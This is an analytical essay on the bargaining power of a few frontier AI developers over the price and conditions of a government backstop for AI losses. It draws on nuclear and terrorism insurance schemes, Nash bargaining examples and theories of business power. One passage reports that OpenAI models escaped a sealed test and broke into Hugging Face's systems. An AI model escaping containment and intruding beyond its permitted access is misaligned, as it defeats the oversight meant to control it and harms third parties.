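# The bargaining power of a few large AI developers over the terms of a government backstop

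## What a public backstop for AI losses is and which of its terms are negotiable

A government backstop for artificial intelligence is a promise by the state to pay losses above what AI companies and their insurers can, or must, cover themselves. Governments already backstop other risks. The United States has done so for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002. Britain set up its own terrorism scheme in 1993, after IRA bombs in London had driven reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) out of the market. Some scholars, insurers and think tanks now want a backstop for AI. Their plans centre on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The price and conditions would have to be negotiated. Because there are so few developers and governments want their products, the developers may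 get cover cheaply, or on the same terms however risky each one is.

The word "backstop" also comes up in arguments about debt. AI companies and their partners borrow heavily to build data centres, and OpenAI's finance chief was talking about financing that construction when she mentioned a government backstop in November 2025. A debt guarantee pays lenders when a borrower defaults, whereas a loss backstop pays for harm that an AI system does to other people. A developer can default because sales disappoint, without having hurt anyone, and a profitable developer can cause a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long paper on how to build an AI insurance market, also discusses a possible AI investment bubble separately from cover for catastrophes. The two kinds of backstop overlap when a damages award is large enough to bankrupt a developer. Victims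 and lenders would then compete for the same assets, so a state that pays the victims also helps the lenders.

### Who would pay today

Suppose a fault in one widely used model leads thousands of businesses to make the same costly mistake in the same week. It is unsettled whether the developer would have to pay for any of the losses. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have few precedents for dividing liability between the company that built a model and the company that deployed it. A claimant who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the industry's norms of care are still forming. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*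 (2026), thinks courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as they might if a driverless car ran a red light, and that frontier developers are often best placed to carry the main responsibility.

Contracts shift much of the cost of AI losses from developers to their customers before any case reaches court. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Other developers offer similar terms. They make an exception for intellectual property claims, where they promise to pay customers' legal liabilities. The cap still applies to claims over deaths, injuries, discrimination or fraud.

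Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and neither name nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers have now filed to exclude AI from their policies, and state commissioners have approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's lawyer could void the defendant's cover just by alleging that AI was used. AIG has permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

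AI developers can buy only a little insurance against AI losses. CSIS cites a press report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the full sum, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), which cites the company's share prospectus. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. An insurer can promise far more than it holds because its customers do not usually all suffer losses at once. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at the same time.

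In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is overdone. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That may well happen for ordinary claims, but it would leave open who pays for a single event that costs as much as the whole cyber insurance market is worth.

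The people and businesses who suffered the loss bear whatever the developer and the insurers do not pay. Large corporate customers can absorb some of it, but small firms and consumers mostly cannot, and outsiders may have no contract to invoke. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed, according to CSIS's September account. That incident did little real damage. After a far worse one, a court could award victims more than the developer owns, which would make the developer "judgment-proof", or unable to pay the full damages. The government would then face pressure to step in anyway. Trout and colleagues call it society's de facto insurer of last resort,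 since it cannot credibly promise beforehand to refuse help.

### Private money first, then the state

Most of the proposals borrow from the American nuclear scheme, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act after insurers had declined to cover reactors on their own. By Trout and colleagues' rounded figures, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, reactor operators together pay about the next $13 billion through charges that fall due only after the accident, and the government covers the rest. An accident costing $20 billion would therefore take $500 million from insurers, $13 billion from the industry and $6.5 billion from the public, while insurers would pay all of a $300 million loss. The size of loss at which the government's cover begins, here about $13.5 billion, is called its attachment point.

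The act limits the operators' liability to the sum of the two lower layers. If damages exceed that sum, the top layer commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but the act sets no amount in advance.

Stetler (2025), in the law-review article *Reinsuring AI*, keeps the three layers but changes which losses the middle one covers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. The reactor operators' pool, by contrast, is meant for catastrophes. Under Stetler's division, the government would therefore probably start paying at a smaller loss, because there would be no large layer of industry money between recurring losses and catastrophic ones. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed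 Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also starts from the nuclear scheme and adds a model for pricing the coverage.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme and then wait. Nobody has the loss data needed to calibrate one, so CSIS would first create a national database of AI incidents. It also wants the statute to specify in advance which kinds of model failure count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the dispute between the drug maker Merck and its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, which involved about $1.4 billion and ended only in 2024.

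The CSIS report is inconsistent about which template to use. Its opening judgments call for a backstop modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the 2002 law under which the federal government shares insurers' terrorism losses. Its detailed recommendation prefers the nuclear model, citing Trout and colleagues' warning that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and has produced moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The report also acknowledges that the nuclear comparison fails in some respects. America has about a hundred commercial reactors, on known sites and under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause damage in thousands of unrelated businesses with no common regulator.

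Trout and colleagues offer components more than a finished plan. They would start with a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which frontier developers would cover one another against catastrophe. Bonds sold to investors could add some capacity, special liability rules could make the risk easier to insure, and the state would cover losses beyond what these sources could pay. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) develops the mutual further and argues that members with their own money at stake would enforce standards and review each other's incidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favours a mutual. Under its proposal, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk and offer cover if developers did not form one. Developers could not meet an insurance requirement through a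 wholly owned in-house insurer, because the largest companies would then insure themselves.

None of these plans yet has dependable dollar figures for AI. CSIS says Trout and colleagues sketched about $500 million in private cover beneath an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in their chapter on catastrophes, sums of that size describe the nuclear scheme, and a note under their diagram of an AI version says its proportions are illustrative. The plans' backers also have interests of their own. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors, and CSIS's funder, Fathom, developed the independent verification bodies that the CSIS report recommends. These interests don't make the designs bad, but no one representing taxpayers drew them up.

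### What has become law

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a backstop for AI losses, and no bill to create one appears to have been introduced. CSIS wrote in September that Washington had no stated position even on whether AI insurance should expand or contract. Existing bills and drafts address other issues. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A month later, the White House task force on AI recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Either change would alter demand for a backstop by changing how much developers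 could owe.

The terrorism programme would help very little. It can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism, and it would not cover a model that fails by accident. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) told the Treasury that most cyber incidents at American companies would probably not qualify. It wants a separate federal programme to reinsure cyber risk.

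China's published plans go further. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI, with pilots in three regions. According to CSIS, the aim is to speed up technology adoption, which is quite different from promising to pay for a frontier developer's worst accident.

### The terms and who gains from them

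The premium is the price of the cover. To break even over time, a government has to charge at least the expected cost, which is the chance of a payout multiplied by its size. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a loss that costs the government $20 billion, the expected cost is $20 million a year, and any lower premium is a taxpayer subsidy to the developer. According to Trout and colleagues, the nuclear scheme has brought the American government a modest net income, but a scheme that covers rare disasters can look profitable for decades before one occurs.

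A second question about price is whether to charge a risk-based premium, which rises with the loss a company is expected to cause. This suits the safest developer, which pays least, and the public, because companies can lower their premiums by making their models safer. The riskiest developer gains from flat terms, which set the same price and conditions for everyone.

A low attachment point favours developers and their insurers because the government takes over losses sooner. Taxpayers prefer a high one, but it can be set too high. If the government's cover began at $13.5 billion, as in the nuclear scheme, and private cover for a developer still ran out at $300 million, victims would go uncompensated for losses between those amounts unless an industry pool covered them. The right level also changes as the private market grows. Trout and colleagues think private cover in the billions is achievable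 by 2030 if insurers cooperate, so an attachment point set for today's small market could soon have the state paying for losses that insurers would have been willing to cover.

With a cap on liability, the developer and its shareholders know the most they can lose. If the state firmly commits to covering losses above the cap, victims may do better than they would by suing a bankrupt company. Otherwise, they bear those losses themselves. Legislators can also channel liability, so that victims may sue only one designated party. If that party is the developer, the businesses that use its models gain most.

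A government that commits to a backstop before any disaster can ask for safety conditions as well as money. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements and more transparency, and Stetler proposes eligibility criteria that change with the technology. Weak conditions save every developer some money, but strict ones need not hurt all developers equally. A developer that already meets a standard may welcome a rule that forces careless rivals to meet it. The government can also offer things that no private insurer could produce, such as summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities.

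Recoupment means charging an industry after a loss to repay what the government paid out. It protects taxpayers and costs developers nothing unless there is a loss, so they may find it easier to accept than a premium. However, a developer that goes bankrupt in the disaster pays little or nothing, and its surviving competitors pay instead, even if they were careful. This can be useful because it gives developers a reason to watch one another. An article in Lawfare bases its proposal on that incentive, making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond any one firm's ability to pay. The charge can also be passed on to customers. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury would recover money through a surcharge on insurance customers.

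The last negotiable term is the backstop's duration. The nuclear scheme runs to 2065, while the terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a bipartisan Senate bill to extend the terrorism programme by seven years. A long duration lets developers and their investors plan, but a short one gives the government regular chances to reset a price that has turned out wrong. Those chances matter more for AI than for reactors because AI products change so quickly.

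### A flat charge worked through

Suppose a backstop covers three developers whose expected costs to the government are $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year. The government needs $90 million a year to break even, and it charges each developer $30 million.

| Developer | Expected annual cost | Flat charge | Overpayment (+) or underpayment (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $30 million | +$20 million |
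| B | $20 million | $30 million | +$10 million |
| C | $60 million | $30 million | −$30 million |
| Total | $90 million | $90 million | 0 |

Taxpayers break even, but A pays three times what its cover is worth and B pays one and a half times. The $30 million they overpay between them subsidises C, the most dangerous of the three. Insurers have raised the same objection to disaster cover for homes. When Senator Adam Schiff revived a plan for federal disaster reinsurance, an insurers' trade group objected that pooling the costs would force people in low-risk states to subsidise those in high-risk ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Senator Schiff Brings Back Idea of Federal Reinsurance Program* (2025).

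The way the charge is set also affects whether developers spend money on safety. Suppose C could halve its expected cost by spending $20 million a year on safety. Its bill would drop by $30 million under a risk-based premium, which is more than the work would cost, but would not change under the flat charge. Even if the government recalculated the flat charge each year, C would spend $20 million to save $10 million, because total expected costs would fall to $60 million and each developer's charge to $20 million.

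If joining is voluntary, A may leave. Covering the other two costs $80 million, so the charge must rise to $40 million each. B's cover is worth only half that, so B has reason to leave too, and C ends up alone with a bill of $60 million. Insurers call this adverse selection. It might not go that far here, because a developer that can find only a few hundred million dollars of private cover may stay even if it is overcharged.

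Flat terms are not necessarily lenient. Terms are lenient if the price is below expected cost or the conditions are weaker than the risk warrants. The flat charge of $30 million each covers the group's full expected cost. A flat charge of $20 million each would be lenient, because the government would collect $60 million against expected costs of $90 million, and taxpayers would cover the other $30 million. A would still overpay by $10 million, B would pay exactly its share, and C would receive a subsidy of $40 million, most of it from taxpayers.

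Real governments do not know the costs in the table's first column, because there is little loss history for frontier models and developers know far more about their systems than any outsider. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes that the government sell developers an indemnity priced by risk, which would require estimating those costs. A government that cannot distinguish A's costs from C's might charge both the same price even if no company pressed for it, so a flat price alone is weak evidence of bargaining power.

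## How dependence on a few suppliers becomes bargaining power

Economists trace bargaining power mainly to each side's walk-away point, which is what it gets if the two never agree. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $340,000 for a house that the owner could sell to someone else for $300,000. The sale creates a gain of $40,000, and splitting it equally gives a price of $320,000. If another bidder then offers the owner $320,000, an equal split raises the price to $330,000, even though the buyer values the house no more than before.

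In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the Princeton mathematician John Nash gave this reasoning its standard form. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain between two rational people should meet. No other available deal should be better for both of them. Two people in identical positions should do equally well, and removing options they would have rejected anyway should not change the outcome. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get by walking away. When the two can settle up in money, each side gets its walk-away value plus half of the total gain from agreeing.

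For a backstop, let *L* be what a developer loses without a deal, *G* what the government loses without one, and *p* the premium the developer pays. A deal leaves the developer better off by *L* − *p* and the government better off by *G* + *p*. The product (*L* − *p*)(*G* + *p*) is largest when the two gains are equal, so *L* − *p* = *G* + *p*, and the premium is:

*p* = (*L* − *G*) / 2

The premium rises as the developer needs a deal more and falls as the government needs one more. If *G* is larger than *L*, the premium is negative, meaning the government pays the developer to take the cover.

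### Five developers and one government

Suppose a country has five frontier developers. The figures here are illustrative and in billions of dollars. Having all five companies' models available is worth 100 to the government, after subtracting expected payouts under the backstop. Having four is worth 97, because the others can do most of the missing company's work, and having none is worth 20. The example assumes for now that a developer without a deal withdraws its models, which costs it 12 in lost business.

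Suppose first that each developer bargains alone and expects the other four to sign. If its talks fail, the government loses 100 − 97 = 3 and the developer loses 12, so an agreement is worth 3 + 12 = 15 to the two of them. They split this equally, so each gains 7.5. The developer avoids a loss of 12, so it pays a premium of 12 − 7.5 = 4.5. The government gains 3 in benefits and 4.5 in premium, for a total of 7.5. Five such deals bring the government 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 in premiums.

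Now suppose the five appoint a single negotiator, and all of them withdraw if the talks fail. The government would lose 100 − 20 = 80 and the developers 5 × 12 = 60, so agreement is worth 140 in total, and each side's half is 70. Staying in business is worth only 60 to the developers, so the government has to pay them another 10, which leaves it with 80 − 10 = 70.

By negotiating together, the developers can threaten the government with a loss of 80, compared with 15 in total (3 each) when they negotiate separately. They capture half of the difference, so joining forces moves 32.5 from the government to them, even though their models are no better and they need the cover just as much.

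The joint deal is lenient however safe the developers are, because its price is below zero and the expected cost of covering them can't be. Governments rarely pay developers in cash to accept insurance, so the payment would more likely come as free cover plus weak safety conditions or public contracts. The separate price of 4.5 is lenient only if covering one developer costs the government more than that on average.

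Even separate bargaining would not produce a full risk-based premium. If one developer's expected cost to the backstop were 2 higher than the others', turning it away would cost the government 1 instead of 3. That developer's premium would rise from 4.5 to 5.5, so it would pay for half of its extra risk and the government would absorb the rest. In joint talks, the government negotiates a single total, which the developers then divide. Equal shares are easy to agree on, so joint bargaining is one possible route to flat terms.

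### Why replaceable suppliers gain by joining forces

The same pattern appears in wage talks. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modelled a firm that negotiates with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organise jointly or separately. Groups that can replace each other organise jointly, because the firm could otherwise play one off against the other, much as the government does with the five developers. Groups organise separately when their work is complementary, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present.

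Complementary suppliers can get more by bargaining separately. Suppose the government relies on one developer and on the only company that makes its chips, and both want cover. Having both suppliers is worth 100 to the government, while having only one or neither is worth 20. Each supplier would lose 12 without a deal. If they bargain separately, either can deprive the government of the whole 80 by refusing a deal, so the government pays each of them (80 − 12) / 2 = 34, or 68 in all. If they bargain together, they can make that threat only once, and the government pays them (80 − 24) / 2 = 28 in total.

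Which case applies to AI depends on what the government would lose. Two models can seem unrelated to their users and still be substitutes from the government's point of view. *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (Ide, 2024) makes this point with a shop that sells three unrelated products. Each product attracts shoppers who then buy the other two, so for shoppers the products are complements. But once the first product has drawn shoppers in, the second may attract few extra people to buy the third. The shop can then manage without either of the first two but suffers badly without both, so their suppliers gain by merging. Two developers whose models do different jobs could be in the same position if a government could cope with losing either one but not both.

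American hospitals provide some evidence. An insurer can often sell a plan that lacks one well-known hospital, but a plan that lacks several may find no buyers. Ide cites one study in which independent hospitals charged insurers 17 percent more after joining a group from outside their local market, and another in which prices rose 7 to 9 percent after mergers between hospitals in different markets of the same state. These hospitals were not competing for the same patients, so ordinary loss of competition does not explain the increases. However, the first study attributes its 17 percent increase to tougher negotiating by the merged groups, so the figures are consistent with the theory but do not prove it.

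*Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2005) shows that suppliers that can replace each other may prefer not to merge when their customers compete with one another and their contracts combine a fixed fee with a price per unit. This result matters less for a national backstop, where the developers face one government, but it could matter more if several governments were competing to attract the same developers.

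### What happens when the assumptions change

The result for the five developers depends on some strong assumptions. The table shows their total payment to the government, in billions of dollars, when one assumption changes at a time. A minus sign means the government pays them.

| Assumption | Developers bargain separately | Developers bargain as one |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22.5 | −10 |
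| Government gets 60 percent of the gain | 30 | 4 |
| Government makes one final offer | 60 | 60 |
| Other deals reopen if one fails | about 9.7 | −10 |
| Developers without a deal operate uncovered | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Nash split the gain equally because he assumed equal bargaining skill. A government that can wait longer than the developers might get more than half. With 60 percent, it gets 9 from each separate deal (3 in benefits and a premium of 6) and 84 from the joint deal (80 in benefits and a payment of 4). Who pays whom therefore depends on the split, so the minus sign in the original example means little. Joining forces is still worth 26 to the developers. It would be worth nothing only if the government could make a single, credible take-it-or-leave-it offer, because it could then charge every developer the full 12 whether they negotiated separately or together. A price fixed by statute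 would come close to such an offer, provided that legislators did not reopen it under pressure.

The separate price also assumes that the other four deals stand if one developer drops out. Economists took this simplification from a companion paper, *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988), and have since used it to study hospitals and cable television. *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2014) shows that it can arise from ordinary rounds of offer and counter-offer when suppliers are substitutes. But if a breakdown with one developer lets the others reopen their terms, the result is a different division, the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across every order in which the parties could have joined.

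That calculation requires values for smaller groups, so suppose one developer's models are worth 80 to the government, two developers' 88, and three developers' 93. Each of the five then pays about 1.9 instead of 4.5. If one left, the government would lose 3 in benefits, and the remaining four would gain bargaining power because they would be harder to replace. Even so, the government ends up nearly 20 better off than if the five bargained as a group.

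Keeping the group united is difficult. Suppose the government approaches one company while the other four hold out. That company's models would raise the government's benefit from 20 to 80, and signing would spare the company a loss of 12, so the deal creates 60 + 12 = 72. To split this equally, the government pays the company 24, whereas its share of the group's payment would have been 2. Once it has signed, the other four can deprive the government of only 20 and stand to lose 48 themselves, so even if they stay together they pay the government 14, or 3.5 each. The government's net payment is still 10. Every member therefore has a reason to sign first, unless something binds it to the others.

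Nash also assumed that each side had full knowledge of what the other wanted, but a government negotiating over AI would have to guess. If officials wrongly put their loss from going without one developer at 10 instead of 3, they would settle for a premium of (12 − 10) / 2 = 1. If a developer instead persuaded them that it would lose only 6 without cover, they would settle for (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5. Developers thus have an incentive to exaggerate how much the country needs them and to play down how much they need the backstop. When both sides bluff, talks can fail even though a deal would have benefited both.

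The most doubtful assumption is that supply stops if the two sides fail to agree. An AI developer can sell to the public without a backstop, and today's developers do so with very little insurance. The assumption does hold in some other trades. Ide describes how the Belgian supermarket chain Delhaize had to stop stocking nearly 300 Unilever products in 2009 after the two companies failed to agree, and how Carrefour removed all PepsiCo products from its shops in four European countries in January 2024. Unilever and PepsiCo could not supply those shops without a contract.

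Suppose that developers without a deal carry on uncovered. Each might lose 4, because lenders and large customers would worry about a ruinous lawsuit. The government might lose 1 for each uncovered company, because after a disaster it would have to leave victims unpaid or improvise a rescue. A developer bargaining alone pays (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, so all five pay 7.5 in total. If they bargain together, they also pay (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5. Joint bargaining now gains them nothing, because leaving five companies uncovered is five times as bad for the government as leaving one. In practice, the losses might not simply add up. A single faulty technique could cause trouble at all five companies at once, and the government might find five simultaneous rescues much more than five times as hard as one.

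Letting developers operate without cover strengthens the government's bargaining position against a united group but weakens it against divided developers, who would have paid 22.5 to avoid shutting down. If the law made cover a condition of operating, failure to reach a deal would again stop supply. The government could then collect more from developers who bargain separately, but a united group could threaten to stop work and blame the law. A compulsory scheme is safer for taxpayers if the law sets the price, or a method for calculating it, before the obligation begins.

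Nash also considered only situations in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent. An uncovered developer can harm people without their consent, and the government may have to pay for the damage. If developers expect a rescue in any case, they lose little by refusing a deal. If that expectation reduced each developer's loss from 4 to 1, the premium would fall to (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, and the developer would get free cover without threatening to withdraw any products.

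A developer can also withhold only part of its supply. It might keep selling to businesses but hold back its most capable model, or turn down hazardous government work. The government would then lose less than if the developer withheld everything, and the size of the loss would depend on how good the substitutes were for what was withheld.

### Deference without a negotiation

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that large businesses can get favourable treatment without bargaining for it. In a market economy, private companies decide where to invest and whom to hire. Politicians cannot order them to expand, but voters punish politicians when jobs disappear. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) explains that this pressure on officials arises automatically from thousands of separate investment decisions and needs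 no organised campaign. Political scientists call it structural power, as distinct from instrumental power, which companies exercise through lobbying, campaign donations and placing their supporters in government.

According to a 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom described a continuing negotiation in which governments sometimes refuse companies but cannot displease them too badly if the economy is to function. He thought companies needed public protection against economic risk before they would invest on the scale that governments wanted, and he counted subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates among the results. A cheap backstop would be another protection of this kind.

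In the five-developer example, structural power affects what officials think they would lose. An official drafting a backstop who worries that a high premium would send investment abroad might choose a low one before any developer asks for it. The terms would then be lenient even though nobody had made a threat, and someone searching lobbying records would find no cause.

Frontier AI fits parts of this account well. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms largely decide what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, but that some states keep considerable power through bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as control over exports of advanced chips. Most other countries depend on foreign suppliers more than those suppliers depend on them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that these countries' access to frontier AI, which they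 get through cloud services, depends on the commercial decisions of foreign firms and the rules of foreign governments. A developer can presumably withdraw a cloud service from a small country more easily than a carmaker can move a factory, so a small country that tried to charge a high premium by itself would be in a weak position.

Early critics of Lindblom's theory objected that if business always has a privileged position, it is hard to explain why governments often regulate or tax it against its will. An essay in The Public Interest sets out the rival pluralist view, in which business is one interest group among many and its influence varies with public opinion, the state of the economy and the skill of particular companies. *The Structural Power of Business* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, names David Vogel as a prominent pluralist critic. It adds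 that later scholars, including Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, who studied bank rescues, have looked at how a company's position in the economy combines with the choices of the people involved.

Hacker and Pierson keep the theory but make it conditional. They call structural power "a variable, not a constant", because it depends on how credible officials find the threat of lost investment, and so partly on how easily a company can go elsewhere. Their main case is American social policy. Before the Great Depression, the states made most of it, and state leaders held back from reform because employers could move to another state. The Depression shifted decisions to Washington, where that threat was much weaker. Employers had to fall back on lobbying in a hostile political climate, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. By the same reasoning, developers would probably have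 less structural power over a federal backstop than over one that California ran alone, though they could still threaten to build in other countries.

Hacker and Pierson also argue that fear of lost investment can rule out some policies but doesn't determine which of the others a government chooses. That fear might therefore keep a very high premium off the agenda without settling the attachment point or the wording of a safety condition, where lobbying matters more. Companies also don't all send the same signal, since a policy that hurts one may help another. Every developer benefits from a low average premium, but as the flat-charge example showed, flat terms make safe developers subsidise risky ones. Structural power therefore explains lenient terms better than it explains flat ones.

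Officials may also misjudge the threat. Bell (2012) argues in *The Power of Ideas* that theories of structural power have given too little attention to the people on whom business exerts it. In his account, political leaders' existing ideas help determine how threatening a possible loss of investment seems, and so how much power a company has over them. Two governments with the same economy and the same developers could therefore offer quite different terms.

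Companies can try to influence those beliefs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have increasingly presented themselves as essential to national security. In one example, Anthropic's leadership argued that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries. Such a claim may be sincere, and even correct. But if officials believe that losing one developer would be a disaster, that developer gets better terms even if others could have replaced it.

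This makes bargaining power hard to detect afterwards. Hacker and Pierson warn against inferring influence from whether companies got what they wanted, or from who won the final vote. The important contest may have been over which options reached the agenda. Suppose Congress debated only free cover and very cheap cover, and chose the cheap version over the developers' objections. The vote would look like a defeat for the industry, even if Congress had left a premium equal to the expected cost out of the debate for fear of losing AI investment.

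## How much governments and AI developers depend on each other

Losing all its AI developers at once would badly hurt the United States, far more than losing one would. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and moved most of its classified AI work elsewhere in about six months. In the bargaining model, the price of a backstop depends partly on the size of the government's loss.

### What the United States has at stake

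A few weeks after OpenAI's finance chief mentioned a government backstop in November 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk recession. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, a Washington anti-monopoly group, disputes this and cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to GDP in 2025. The gap may come partly from imports, which statisticians subtract when they count investment towards GDP. A data centre full of Taiwanese chips therefore adds much less to American output than it costs. If construction stopped, those imports would stop too, so the direct loss of output would be smaller than Sacks's figure implies.

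A fall in the stock market could still cause a recession. On March 5, 2026, eight American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, were together worth $22 trillion, or 36 percent of the S&P 500 share index. At the peak of the dot-com bubble, the top eight made up 15 percent. If the eight technology companies lost a third of their value, the index would fall by 12 percent even if no other share price changed. About 60 percent of Americans own shares, compared with 10 percent at the time of the 1929 crash.

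These numbers overstate how much depends on frontier developers, because Apple mostly sells phones and Amazon earns a lot from retail. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in March. Private investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, together less than 6 percent of the eight companies' total value.

The jobs the AI industry provides give it little influence over politicians. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors alone did in 2008, and OpenAI employs roughly 4,000. Leicht adds in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the carmakers' workers lived in Michigan, a politically important state, whereas most of OpenAI's live in California, which matters less in elections. The Open Markets Institute counts $51 billion in federal tax breaks for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla in 2025, but this figure measures the revenue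 the Treasury gave up and does not show how much tax the companies paid.

The government also uses the models itself. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer a government version to all three branches. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it in February 2026, those that cut or suspended access included the Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the nuclear safety regulator, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Treasury finished doing so within a week, while the health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Civilian agencies therefore used Claude widely but perhaps didn't depend on it heavily. Military use went further. A Pentagon system called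 Maven has used Claude to rank targets.

### Whether the industry is vital at all

The Open Markets Institute thinks the country could manage without much of what AI developers provide. Its report is about rescuing companies from their debts, but the argument also applies to a loss backstop. If the industry is not vital, the government would lose little from failed talks, even if every developer walked away together.

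On security, the institute argues that the AI tools with real military value, such as computer vision, are mostly different from the chatbots and similar systems the money is going into. It considers generative AI too error-prone for life-or-death decisions. It cites Pentagon-sponsored hackathons in 2023 and 2024, and later war games in which Army War College strategists found that commanders relied too heavily on flawed AI advice. The Pentagon's own research agency could fund research on useful military applications without a subsidy for the whole industry.

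The institute sees no evidence that generative AI has raised productivity. It points out that the eight largest technology companies more than tripled in value between the start of 2021 and the end of 2025, while American workers' real wages fell slightly. It accepts that a crash would probably bring a recession but thinks a bailout would only prolong an unbalanced boom. A failed technology company could go through ordinary bankruptcy because it does not hold the deposits that people use to pay their bills.

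The security argument has weakened, because models have improved greatly since the hackathons and the government has continued to seek out the newest ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports from around that time, which the District Court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The Pentagon was then in court defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

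The bankruptcy argument is better, though it doesn't work for disasters. A court can keep a bankrupt developer's models running while it restructures the company's debts, but it can't create money to compensate people those models have harmed.

Leicht gives the strongest reply to the institute. He thinks America and its allies have an interest in keeping American companies at the frontier, and that the government may reasonably take on some financial risk to keep them there. American law and infrastructure were not built for this technology. He argues that without help on data, litigation, energy and permits, progress would slow or move abroad, often to rival countries. His argument doesn't depend on how much AI added to GDP last year, so the institute's economic figures don't refute it.

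Leicht's argument is about the AI industry as a whole, and he asks whether a government that needs AI also needs OpenAI. He doubts that a bailout was ever likely. If one company failed, other organisations could hire its researchers and use its chips and data centres, although investors would lose a lot of money. A crash would also weaken the case for rescue, because voters could ask why companies selling such an important technology had missed their revenue targets.

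Leicht worries that OpenAI's collapse could bring down others. The company has signed deals with chipmakers, data-centre builders and foreign governments, and investors treat it as a stand-in for AI in general. But a developer that only turns down the government's backstop terms stays in business, keeps paying its suppliers and gives investors less reason to panic, so its refusal should worry officials less than its bankruptcy would.

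### Finding a substitute

By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That makes at least three possible substitutes, all American. More can't be added quickly, because a new developer needs security clearance first, and Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting.

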